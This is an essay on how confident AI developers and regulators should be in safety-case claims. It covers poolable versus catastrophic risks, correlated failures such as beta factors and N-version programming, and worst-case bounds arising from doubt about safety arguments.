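# Choosing confidence levels for AI safety margins when failures cannot be averaged out

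## The question and the terms it needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, a company that wants to operate a nuclear plant or an oil platform has to write one. A reviewer looks for flaws in it, and someone then decides whether the facility may run. AI developers and governments have recently taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. No safety case removes all doubt, so the person who decides must settle how confident they need to be that the system is safe. Whether the required confidence should depend on the kind of failure is an open question. Some failures are small and so frequent that their total harm is predictable, while others happen once and cannot be offset by good outcomes elsewhere.

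### Safety cases

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Most other industries at the time relied on design rules for assurance. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a firm could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own system might fail (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). One was the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The practice has since spread to rail, cars, aviation, medicine and defence (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Britain's standard nuclear site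 licence legally requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case (Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*).

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the scope within which it holds, the objectives that define "safe enough", the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to release a model that performs a million office tasks a day, such as booking travel, answering customers' emails and filling in invoices. When the model makes an error, the developer refunds the customer, say, $50. The model also has some chance, not precisely known, of contributing to a single catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

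The scope would then cover who may use the model and which safeguards must be running. The objectives would include a failure limit for each kind of harm, which is the highest probability of failure the safety claim allows per task, year or decision. The developer might set the limit for refunds at one error in 10,000 tasks. For the catastrophe, it might borrow an example from Buhl and colleagues, in which the risk becomes unacceptable once the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in 10 million a year.

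Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, and that some engineers believe they create false assurance. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases in particular. They point out that an aerospace safety case follows a system from the first design decisions until it is scrapped, whereas the AI literature mostly argues, at the point of release, that tests found nothing bad. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. Decision-makers may therefore have to accept a lot of doubt.

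### Claims, evidence and confidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) defines a claim as a statement about the world that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation or an experiment, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Confidence is how strongly a person believes the claim after looking at the argument and the evidence.

Plenty of evidence can still give little reason for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing. Engineers testing a program need a way to judge whether each output is correct. They claim that their method is sound, and their evidence is that it worked well on the previous version of the program. A critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and they have, a little. The old results are irrelevant to the part that changed, and unless someone can find out more, Bloomfield and Rushby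 treat the evidence as worthless.

The general test behind this verdict is whether the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure divides the difference between those two probabilities by their sum, so a score near zero means weak evidence. Suppose a safe model would pass a safety test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time. The score is 0.09 divided by 1.89, or about 0.05, so a pass is very weak evidence that the model is safe, even if the developer reports it truthfully.

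Some engineers write the two down separately. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* proposes one argument about how the designers dealt with each hazard and a second, called the confidence argument, about why anyone should believe the first.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence in a claim as the subjective probability that the claim is true, and doubt as one minus confidence. They stress that this probability is a judgement, ideally reached by consensus among assessors, rather than a measured frequency. It therefore differs from the "confidence level" of a statistics textbook, although test results can inform it. Doubt almost never reaches zero, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues call "the inevitability of uncertainty" in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based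 Systems*.

### Two numbers in one sentence

The sentence "we are 95% confident that the failure probability is below one in 10,000" contains two probabilities that people mix up. One in 10,000 is the failure limit, which applies to the model. The 95% is the confidence, which is how sure the people who assessed the model are, based on the argument they relied on, that its failure probability is below that limit.

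In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) trace the two numbers to two kinds of uncertainty. The first is uncertainty in the world. Even if the error rate were known perfectly, nobody could tell which of tomorrow's tasks the model would get wrong. The second is uncertainty in the assessment, since the testers may have picked unrepresentative tasks or relied on a false assumption. The three researchers thought engineers had long neglected this second kind.

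Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, admit that putting a probability on a claim that itself contains a probability "can be confusing", and they compare it to weather forecasting. If a forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can claim 95% confidence. That figure describes how reliable the forecasting is, whatever the forecast is.

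The sentence means that there is a 5% chance that the true error rate is above the limit, not that the model succeeds at 95% of its tasks. It does not specify how far above the limit the rate could be. A true rate of one in 9,000 would not matter, but at one in ten the developer would owe 100,000 refunds a day.

The two numbers can also change independently. Fixing a fault lowers the failure probability, while running more tests and finding no failures raises confidence without changing the model. Much of British nuclear regulation rests on the principle that the failure rate should be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group that included two of *Confidence*'s three authors proposed a companion principle, that one should be as confident as reasonably practicable that the claimed rate is true. As of 2007, regulators had not adopted it.

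For a fixed body of evidence, though, a developer can make a stronger claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more, as Barrett and colleagues observe. Suppose the developer has run 30,000 typical tasks without an error, errors are independent, and it considered every error rate equally likely beforehand. From the same tests, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, 99% confident that it is below one in 6,500, or 78% confident that it is below one in 20,000. A demand for "99% confidence" is therefore meaningless unless it comes with a limit on the error rate.

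### Losses that average out and losses that do not

At an error rate of one in 10,000, the office model makes about 100 errors a day and costs the developer about $5,000 in refunds. If the errors are independent, the daily count will be between 80 and 120 on about 19 days in 20, so the developer can budget for the cost. This is a poolable risk, meaning one that consists of many small, largely independent, recoverable losses whose total is predictable. The finance term for such a risk is diversifiable. A risk is unpoolable if its loss is too large, too irreversible or too dependent on a shared cause for other outcomes to offset it.

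Losses average out only if there are many trials, the losses have separate causes, and each loss is small enough to survive. Insurers have worked with much the same conditions for decades, and the Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, has checked generative AI against them.

- **Many trials.** An insurer needs a large pool of similar risks and enough past losses to estimate how often they occur. AI is too new to have supplied much data, although the Geneva Association expects enough losses to accumulate in the medium term. The uses of AI also vary so much that similar risks are hard to collect in one pool.
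- **Separate causes.** Losses should occur at random, and one customer's loss should not bring on the next customer's. AI products spread quickly and across the world, so one fault can reach many policyholders, and several lines of insurance, at the same time.
- **Survivable losses.** The worst case has to fit within the insurer's capacity. The Geneva Association doubts that this holds for a faulty diagnostic system in wide medical use.

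Of these conditions, the need for separate causes is the easiest to overlook. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims. The same article describes a court making Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. One invented discount is a trivial loss for an airline. A fault that made every airline's chatbot invent discounts at the same time would add up to a much larger loss, even though each individual loss would look the same.

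The refunds are therefore poolable only if the errors have separate causes. A shared cause is one fault, or one mistaken assumption, that makes many deployments fail together. If an update leaves the model unable to read dates, a large share of the day's million tasks may fail at once. If all of them fail, the refunds come to $50 million. A large company would survive that loss but a start-up probably wouldn't, so whether a risk is poolable depends partly on who bears it.

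A catastrophe meets none of the conditions for averaging out failures. It needs to happen only once, it harms everyone it reaches, and no number of routine tasks done correctly can make up for the deaths it causes.

The developer would also discover a wrong claim about office tasks sooner than a wrong claim about the catastrophe. Suppose the true error rate on office tasks is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. The developer sees about 1,000 refund requests on the first day rather than the 100 it expected, and it starts looking for the fault. Suppose instead that the true chance of the catastrophe is one in 1,000 a year rather than one in 10 million. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be 99% likely, and after those ten years nobody could tell from the accident record that the claim was false.

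### Safety margins and the possible answers

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the estimated risk and the acceptable risk that allows for error in the estimate. If the acceptable error rate is one in 10,000 and a developer releases a model only once its estimated error rate is one in 50,000, the margin is a factor of five. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that assessors of the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station marked down its reliability by a factor of ten because of doubts about how it had been developed.

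AI policy also uses safety margins. Developers publish their rules for handling severe risks in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, commits its signatories to include a margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for models becoming more capable after the assessment, tests failing to reveal everything a model can do, and people or models getting around the safeguards. The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no figure.

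The developer must therefore work out what is appropriate, and in particular whether it must be more confident in its claim about the catastrophe than in its claim about the refunds. There are four possible answers.

1. **The same confidence for both.** The developer must be, say, 95% confident of each claim. The limits already differ, at one in 10,000 per task and one in 10 million per year, and on this view that difference is all the extra caution the catastrophe calls for.
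2. **A higher confidence for the catastrophe.** The limits stay where they are, but the developer must be 99.9% confident, for example, that the catastrophe is within its limit. Barrett and colleagues hold that the required confidence has to rise as a system becomes more safety-critical. Bloomfield and colleagues noticed that people seem to expect something similar of safety integrity levels, the graded reliability bands of an international engineering standard.
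3. **The same confidence with a stricter failure limit.** The developer needs 95% confidence for both claims, but the limit for the catastrophe drops from one in 10 million a year to, say, one in a billion. Bloomfield and colleagues had seen related reasoning in real safety cases: engineers who needed a failure probability below one in 1,000 would set out to show that it was below one in 10,000. A regulator could also tighten the limit and raise the confidence together.
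4. **No confidence level at all, only an expected loss.** The developer lists the failure rates that might be true, weights each by its probability, and multiplies by the cost. If there is a 95% chance that the error rate is one in 10,000 and a 5% chance that it is one in 1,000, the developer should expect 145 errors a day, or $7,250 in refunds. It does the same sum for the catastrophe and weighs both results against the benefits of release. Doubt counts in the sum like any other probability, and there is no separate bar for it to clear.

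## When failures average out and when they do not

The expected loss of $7,250 a day in the last of these answers is a weighted average of a likely bill of about $5,000 and an unlikely one of about $50,000. Almost no day will cost close to $7,250. An expected loss predicts the actual loss well only when the total is made up of many losses with separate causes. The mathematics of pooling gives the number of losses needed and the amount of shared cause that makes the prediction unreliable.

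### How pooling shrinks a margin

Suppose the developer faces n losses with the same average size and the same standard deviation s, which measures how far each loss typically is from that average. The variance of each loss is s². The correlation r between two losses is zero if they are independent and one if they always rise and fall together.

The variance of the total has two parts. Each loss contributes its own variance, which makes n·s² in all. Each loss also forms a pair with each of the others, and every such pairing contributes r·s². There are n(n − 1) pairings, so the variance of the total is n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

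variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is zero, the variance is s²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The variance never falls below r·s² when r is above zero, however many losses the developer adds.

Suppose the developer wants a reserve, on top of the expected loss, that covers its actual losses with 99% probability. Suppose also, for now, that s and r are known, so the only uncertainty is how the losses turn out. If losses are normally distributed, the reserve must be 2.33 standard deviations.

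| Number of losses | Correlation | Reserve per loss | Equivalent number of independent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.33 s | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.023 s | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.077 s | about 900 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.23 s | about 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.74 s | about 10 |

Pooling 10,000 independent losses cuts the reserve per loss by a factor of 100. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.1, pooling cuts the reserve by a factor of only about three, no better than pooling ten independent losses. Small correlations matter this much because the variance of the total is the sum of 10,000 individual variances and nearly 100 million covariances between losses.

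*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated financial markets, predicts the same kind of floor, with correlated risk persisting as the number of agents grows. Its experiments found synchronised failures but did not test the effect of adding agents.

Even independent losses do not always average out. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is 1/x, for any x above one. Very large losses are then rare, but large enough to make the expected loss infinite. One such loss exceeds $10 million with probability 10%. The average of two independent ones exceeds $10 million with probability 11.5%, so sharing the two losses equally makes a loss above $10 million more likely for both parties. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) shows that pooling losses of this type can raise the risk at every threshold. Real losses have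 an upper limit, so their expected value is finite, but if the limit is high enough, a pool of realistic size may behave as though there were no limit. This is a mathematical reason for the condition that each loss must be small enough to survive.

### One model and a million tasks

The table took the failure rate as known. A developer usually does not know it, and that alone is enough to correlate the failures.

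Suppose the developer is 95% confident in its safety argument for the office model. The model fails on one task in 100,000 if the argument is right and one in 100 if it is wrong. The expected failure rate is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.00051. Over a million tasks, that is about 510 expected failures.

If a different model handles each task, and each model's safety argument has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the number of failures averages 510, with a standard deviation of 23. The good and bad models average out, so a budget for about 560 failures would be enough 99% of the time.

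When a single model instead handles all million tasks, the developer will see about 10 failures if the argument is right and about 10,000 if it is wrong. The average is still 510, but a count near 510 practically never occurs. The standard deviation is about 2,180, nearly 100 times as large as in the previous case, even though the correlation between the failures of any two tasks is only about 0.009.

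In this example, the required confidence level matters far more with one shared model than with separate models. With separate models, a developer must budget for about 545 failures to be 94% sure its budget is large enough, and about 549 to be 96% sure. With one shared model, it must budget for fewer than 20 failures at 94% and about 9,900 at 96%. At $50 a refund, that raises the budget from less than $1,000 to nearly $500,000. The jump comes at 95% because the developer is 95% confident in its argument. A budget set at a lower confidence level leaves out the possibility that the argument is wrong, while one set at a higher level must cover that possibility in full.

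Running many tasks averages out uncertainty about which ones will fail and how many failures a known failure rate will produce. It does not average out uncertainty about the assessment itself, because if the assessment's argument is mistaken, the mistake applies to every task.

Repeated trials can still show that the safety argument is wrong. If the developer tries the model on 1,000 tasks before releasing it, a bad model would almost certainly fail at least once. If there are no failures, the probability that the argument is wrong drops from 5% to about two in a million. This assumes that the trial tasks resemble the real ones and that the model doesn't change afterwards, so the trials would miss a fault introduced by a later update. The method also works only because each failure does little harm and failures are frequent if the argument is wrong. Developers can't use it where a single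 failure would be a catastrophe.

The developer could instead divide the work among 100 models, each with a separate safety argument and 10,000 tasks. The count would then be 510, give or take about 220. That spread is much smaller than with a single model, but still ten times what it would be with a million models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes applications in healthcare, finance and education that run on the same few models, and it warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that if several firms screen people with the same model, a person it wrongly rejects may have no second chance anywhere.

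### Shared causes in reliability engineering

Engineers ran into the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one to work. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, they fail together once in a million demands. But both pumps may have the same design flaw, or the same technician may have serviced both badly.

One of the oldest ways to allow for this is the beta factor, which Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. The model splits a part's failure probability between failures of that part alone and failures that disable every part in the group at once. Beta is the fraction that is shared. If beta is 0.05, the pumps have a shared failure probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. The chance that both fail separately is still about one in a million, so it hardly matters.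 The backup makes the plant about 20 times safer than a single pump would, rather than 1,000 times. A third identical pump would add almost nothing, since the shared failure would disable it as well. However many identical parts are added, the risk cannot fall below beta times the failure probability of one part, much as the variance cannot fall below r·s².

Data exist for physical equipment. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) compares estimates from American nuclear plants of a related quantity, the share of failure events that hit several parts at once. In groups of two parts, both failed in an estimated 4.7% of events in the 1980–1995 data and 1.7% in the 1995–2005 data. In groups of four, all four failed in 1.9% and 0.4% of events respectively. Doubling the number of parts therefore made a total failure only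 about 2.5 to 4 times rarer as a share of events. If each part failed independently once in 1,000 demands, a total failure would have become about two million times rarer.

These estimates require considerable judgement, because analysts must decide from written reports whether two failures had a common cause. The regular updates to the estimates also shared an error. Ma and colleagues found that the software that produced them still used a table of starting assumptions from 2005, although the reports from 2007 onwards printed a newer one.

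Software is worse than hardware in this respect, since identical copies contain identical mistakes. Shorthill and colleagues had too little data to measure the difference, so they adapted a hardware scoring scheme in which experts grade a system's defences against shared failures, and raised the highest possible beta from 0.3 to 0.999. They applied both versions to a reactor shutdown system with eight identical processors in four divisions. From these scores, they estimated that shared causes account for about 17% of a processor's hardware failure probability and 99.7% of its software failure probability. These shared failures disable either all eight processors or the two in one division.

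The 99.7% is an expert score under a ceiling that the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence about the exact figure. The reasoning behind it also applies to copies of an AI model, but the scheme lowers beta when the copies receive different inputs, and customers do give an office model different tasks. A mistake that depends on an odd detail of one invoice may therefore happen only once, but an inability to read dates will cause mistakes across many tasks.

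### Separately written programs fail together too

One way to avoid identical mistakes is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

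Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification but were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran every version on a million further tests and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had tested several million times.

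Of the 27 program versions, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, we would expect about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared education at one of them does not explain the result. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes. One explanation they considered is that some parts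 of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment covered one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

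Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They generated 69 programs using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. On the million-test run, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common shared mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Programs from different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same tests.

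Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found a mean of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. No failures occurred in 68% of groups, compared with 56% of single programs. The gain came largely from outvoting the worst program, which failed 10,469 times on its own, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. But at the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

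Multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards in a safety case gives the correct result only if the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that redundant AI agents built on one model can fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

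### Catastrophic risks accumulate

The refund bill becomes easier to predict as the number of tasks grows, but catastrophes don't average out over the years in the same way, because each additional year is another opportunity for one to happen. If the chance is p in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 becomes 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century, while one in 10 million becomes only about one in 100,000 over a century. Whether a yearly limit is strict enough therefore depends partly on how long people will go on taking the risk.

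The same calculation applies when several developers each take one "small" risk. If ten developers each run a model with a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, their combined risk is about 1% a year. Over ten years, the accumulated chance is 9.5%, the same as for one developer over a century, because both add up to 100 developer-years. Yet each of the ten could truthfully say that its own risk was one in 1,000 a year. To keep the combined risk at one in 1,000 a year, each would have to reduce its own to about one in 10,000. This supports the third answer, a stricter failure limit, and the right limit depends on how many others are taking the same risk.

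The sum assumes that the developers' risks are independent. Correlation, which harms a pool of refunds, makes this total smaller. At the extreme, one hidden cause would make all ten models fail in the same year or none of them. The chance of a catastrophe in any year would then be one in 1,000 instead of 1%. But developers couldn't safely count on that reduction without evidence that their models would fail together.

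The chance that at least one safety argument is wrong also grows with the number of developers. Suppose 20 developers each release a model once they are 95% confident that its risk is within the limit, and their arguments are right or wrong independently. On average one of the 20 claims is false, and there is a 64% chance that at least one is. If the claims are about refunds, a developer that is wrong pays more than it planned and notices within days, but if they are about catastrophes, probably nobody can tell which model is over the limit. To reduce the 64% chance to 5%, each developer would need to be about 99.7% confident.

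This favours the second answer, a higher confidence level for the catastrophe, but less strongly than it appears from the numbers. A false claim is not itself a catastrophe, and the one bad model may be only slightly over its limit.

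## How doubt about the argument limits the risk that can be claimed

A developer needs evidence to be 99.7% confident in a safety claim. For office tasks, the simplest evidence is a long run of test tasks without an error, and the developer can work out how long the run must be with a short calculation.

### Testing without a failure

If a model's error rate is p and its errors are independent, it completes n tasks without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Call the failure limit L and the doubt the developer will accept x. The developer needs enough tests that a model exactly at the limit would pass all of them with probability x or less:

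(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ x, so n must be at least about −ln(x) / L

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 95% confidence takes about 3/L tests, all without an error.

| Failure limit | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% | Tests for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

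If the developer considered every error rate equally likely before testing, these textbook confidence levels are also the probabilities that the claim is true, though the number of tests required may differ by one. A single error during testing would raise the number required from the table's 30,000 to about 47,000.

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many tests, while making the risk limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many. If a shortage of tests were the only source of doubt, developers could easily run enough tests to be very confident.

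There are also other sources of doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the calculation assumes each kind of task is as common in the tests as in real use, and that whoever checks the outputs notices every failure. The tests must also be independent. Suppose the developer's 30,000 tests are really 1,000 invoices, each reworded 30 times, and the model gets either all the versions of an invoice right or none. The developer then has only 1,000 independent tests, which support a limit of about one in 330 at 95% confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

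### Why testing cannot support very low limits

The office model handles a million tasks a day, so three million test tasks are about three days' work. But the developer would need 30 million years without the catastrophe to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that its chance is below one in 10 million a year.

Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for over a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies on test, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and cost rarely allows more than ten copies. Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the long testing time. Butler and Finelli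 extrapolated from the bug records of six programs and estimated that the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing to appear.

They did find an exception. If a system receives one input a day in service and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. Office tasks are a bit like this, since a developer can run many copies of a model cheaply. The developer can also test how often the model answers dangerous requests, but not how often real attackers would turn those answers into a catastrophe.

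Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a simple rule. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion about its reliability, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore already have seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years. One who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million must essentially have believed the program was that reliable before testing began.

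Littlewood and Strigini then asked what could justify such a strong belief:

- **A good track record.** If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give only 92%.
- **Mathematical proof.** Proofs can contain mistakes. Even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.
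- **Debugging.** The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later fixes achieve less. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but they thought it did not help nearly enough. They blamed a lack of evidence rather than a lack of good statistical methods, so the statistical work of the three decades since then does not overturn their conclusion. They advised designing a system's surroundings so that its software does not need to be extremely reliable.

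### The worst-case bound

Developers may still claim a very low limit on the basis of a safety argument rather than tests alone. Bishop and colleagues worked out how much risk such a claim leaves. Suppose an expert believes, with doubt x, that a system's failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. There are two cases. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the next use of the system fails with probability y at most. With probability x the claim is false, and the next use might be certain to fail. The overall chance of failure can therefore be as high as

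(1 − x)·y + x·1 = x + y − xy

For a limit of one in a million and 5% doubt, the bound is 0.05 + 0.000001 − 0.00000005, or just over 5%, almost all of which comes from the doubt. If the developer tightened the limit to one in a billion but remained 95% confident, the bound would still be just over 5%.

Suppose the developer wants the overall chance of failure to be no more than one in 1,000, even in the worst case, where the system is certain to fail if the safety argument is wrong. If the argument sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of failure, the developer needs to be 99.91% confident in the argument. With a limit of one in a million, it needs to be 99.9001% confident, and even with a claim that the system never fails, it needs to be 99.9% confident. Once the limit is well below the doubt about the argument, a stricter limit barely reduces the worst-case risk.

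Bloomfield and colleagues called this result "unforgiving". Claiming an overall chance of one in 100,000 requires more than 99.999% confidence, and they doubted that real experts would claim that much confidence or that anyone would believe them if they did. For the catastrophe limit of one in 10 million a year, the developer would need more than 99.99999% confidence.

Regulators accepted a reliability claim ten times weaker for the Sizewell B protection software because experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant had found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for a separate hardware system. Bishop and colleagues observe that it was unclear how confident anyone was in either number, or how confident the regulators needed to be.

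The bound applies only to the next use of the system, and compounding it over many uses as if they were independent overstates the risk. If the argument is mistaken, it is mistaken for every use, so the chance of any failure in 100 uses is still only about 5% at worst. Treating them as 100 independent 5% chances would give 99.4%. Salako (2025) derives worst-case probabilities for these longer periods in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

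### Flawed arguments and tiny probabilities

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied similar reasoning to global catastrophes. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the actual probability is

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

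In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, so the risk is 1,000 times higher than the report's estimate. Unlike the worst-case bound, this calculation allows for a flawed argument whose conclusion is still true, or nearly true.

Error rates in science and medicine make it hard to believe that the chance of a flaw in a careful argument is anywhere near one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite dose errors in about 1–2% of hospital drug administrations, and mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.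 None of these figures comes from safety cases. Retractions also miss many serious errors, and many of the statistical mistakes were only slips in rounding or copying.

Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. The error may also be in the scientific theory or the model of the situation, not the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

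Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in an argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the estimate as higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. They also respond to the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. Finally, they consider the possibility that their own paper is wrong. If there is a 90% chance that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the combined probability is about one in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure.

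Correcting for doubt about the argument matters only when the estimated probability is tiny and the stakes are high. An extra one-in-a-million chance hardly matters for a house fire, but it matters for an event that would kill a billion people.

### How wrong a wrong claim can be

The worst-case bound assumes that the system is certain to fail if the claim is false, which is usually far too pessimistic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces certain failure with a fallback limit w, which the assessors trust even if the main claim is false. The bound becomes (1 − x)·y + x·w, where x is the probability that the claim is false and y is the claimed limit. If the assessors are 99% confident in a limit of one in a billion and sure that the true figure is no worse than one in 1,000, the chance of an accident is at most about one in 100,000.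 This is 1,000 times lower than the 1% worst-case bound, but 10,000 times higher than the original claim.

This formula shows why 95% confidence could be enough for refunds but not for the catastrophe. With a fallback limit of one in 1,000 for both, the bound for office tasks is 1.45 in 10,000, or 1.45 times the limit for those tasks. The bound for the catastrophe is about one in 20,000 a year, or 500 times its limit. The gap arises because a developer can rule out large errors about office tasks with a few thousand tests, but has no comparable way to rule them out for the catastrophe. The severity of the harm does not cause the gap, since both bounds would be 1.45 times their limits if both claims could be wrong by at most a factor of ten.

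Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety claims were badly wrong. They have the impression that carefully argued claims are usually not very dangerously wrong, but they call for research into how often such claims fail and by how much. Until someone does that research, w is largely a matter of judgement.

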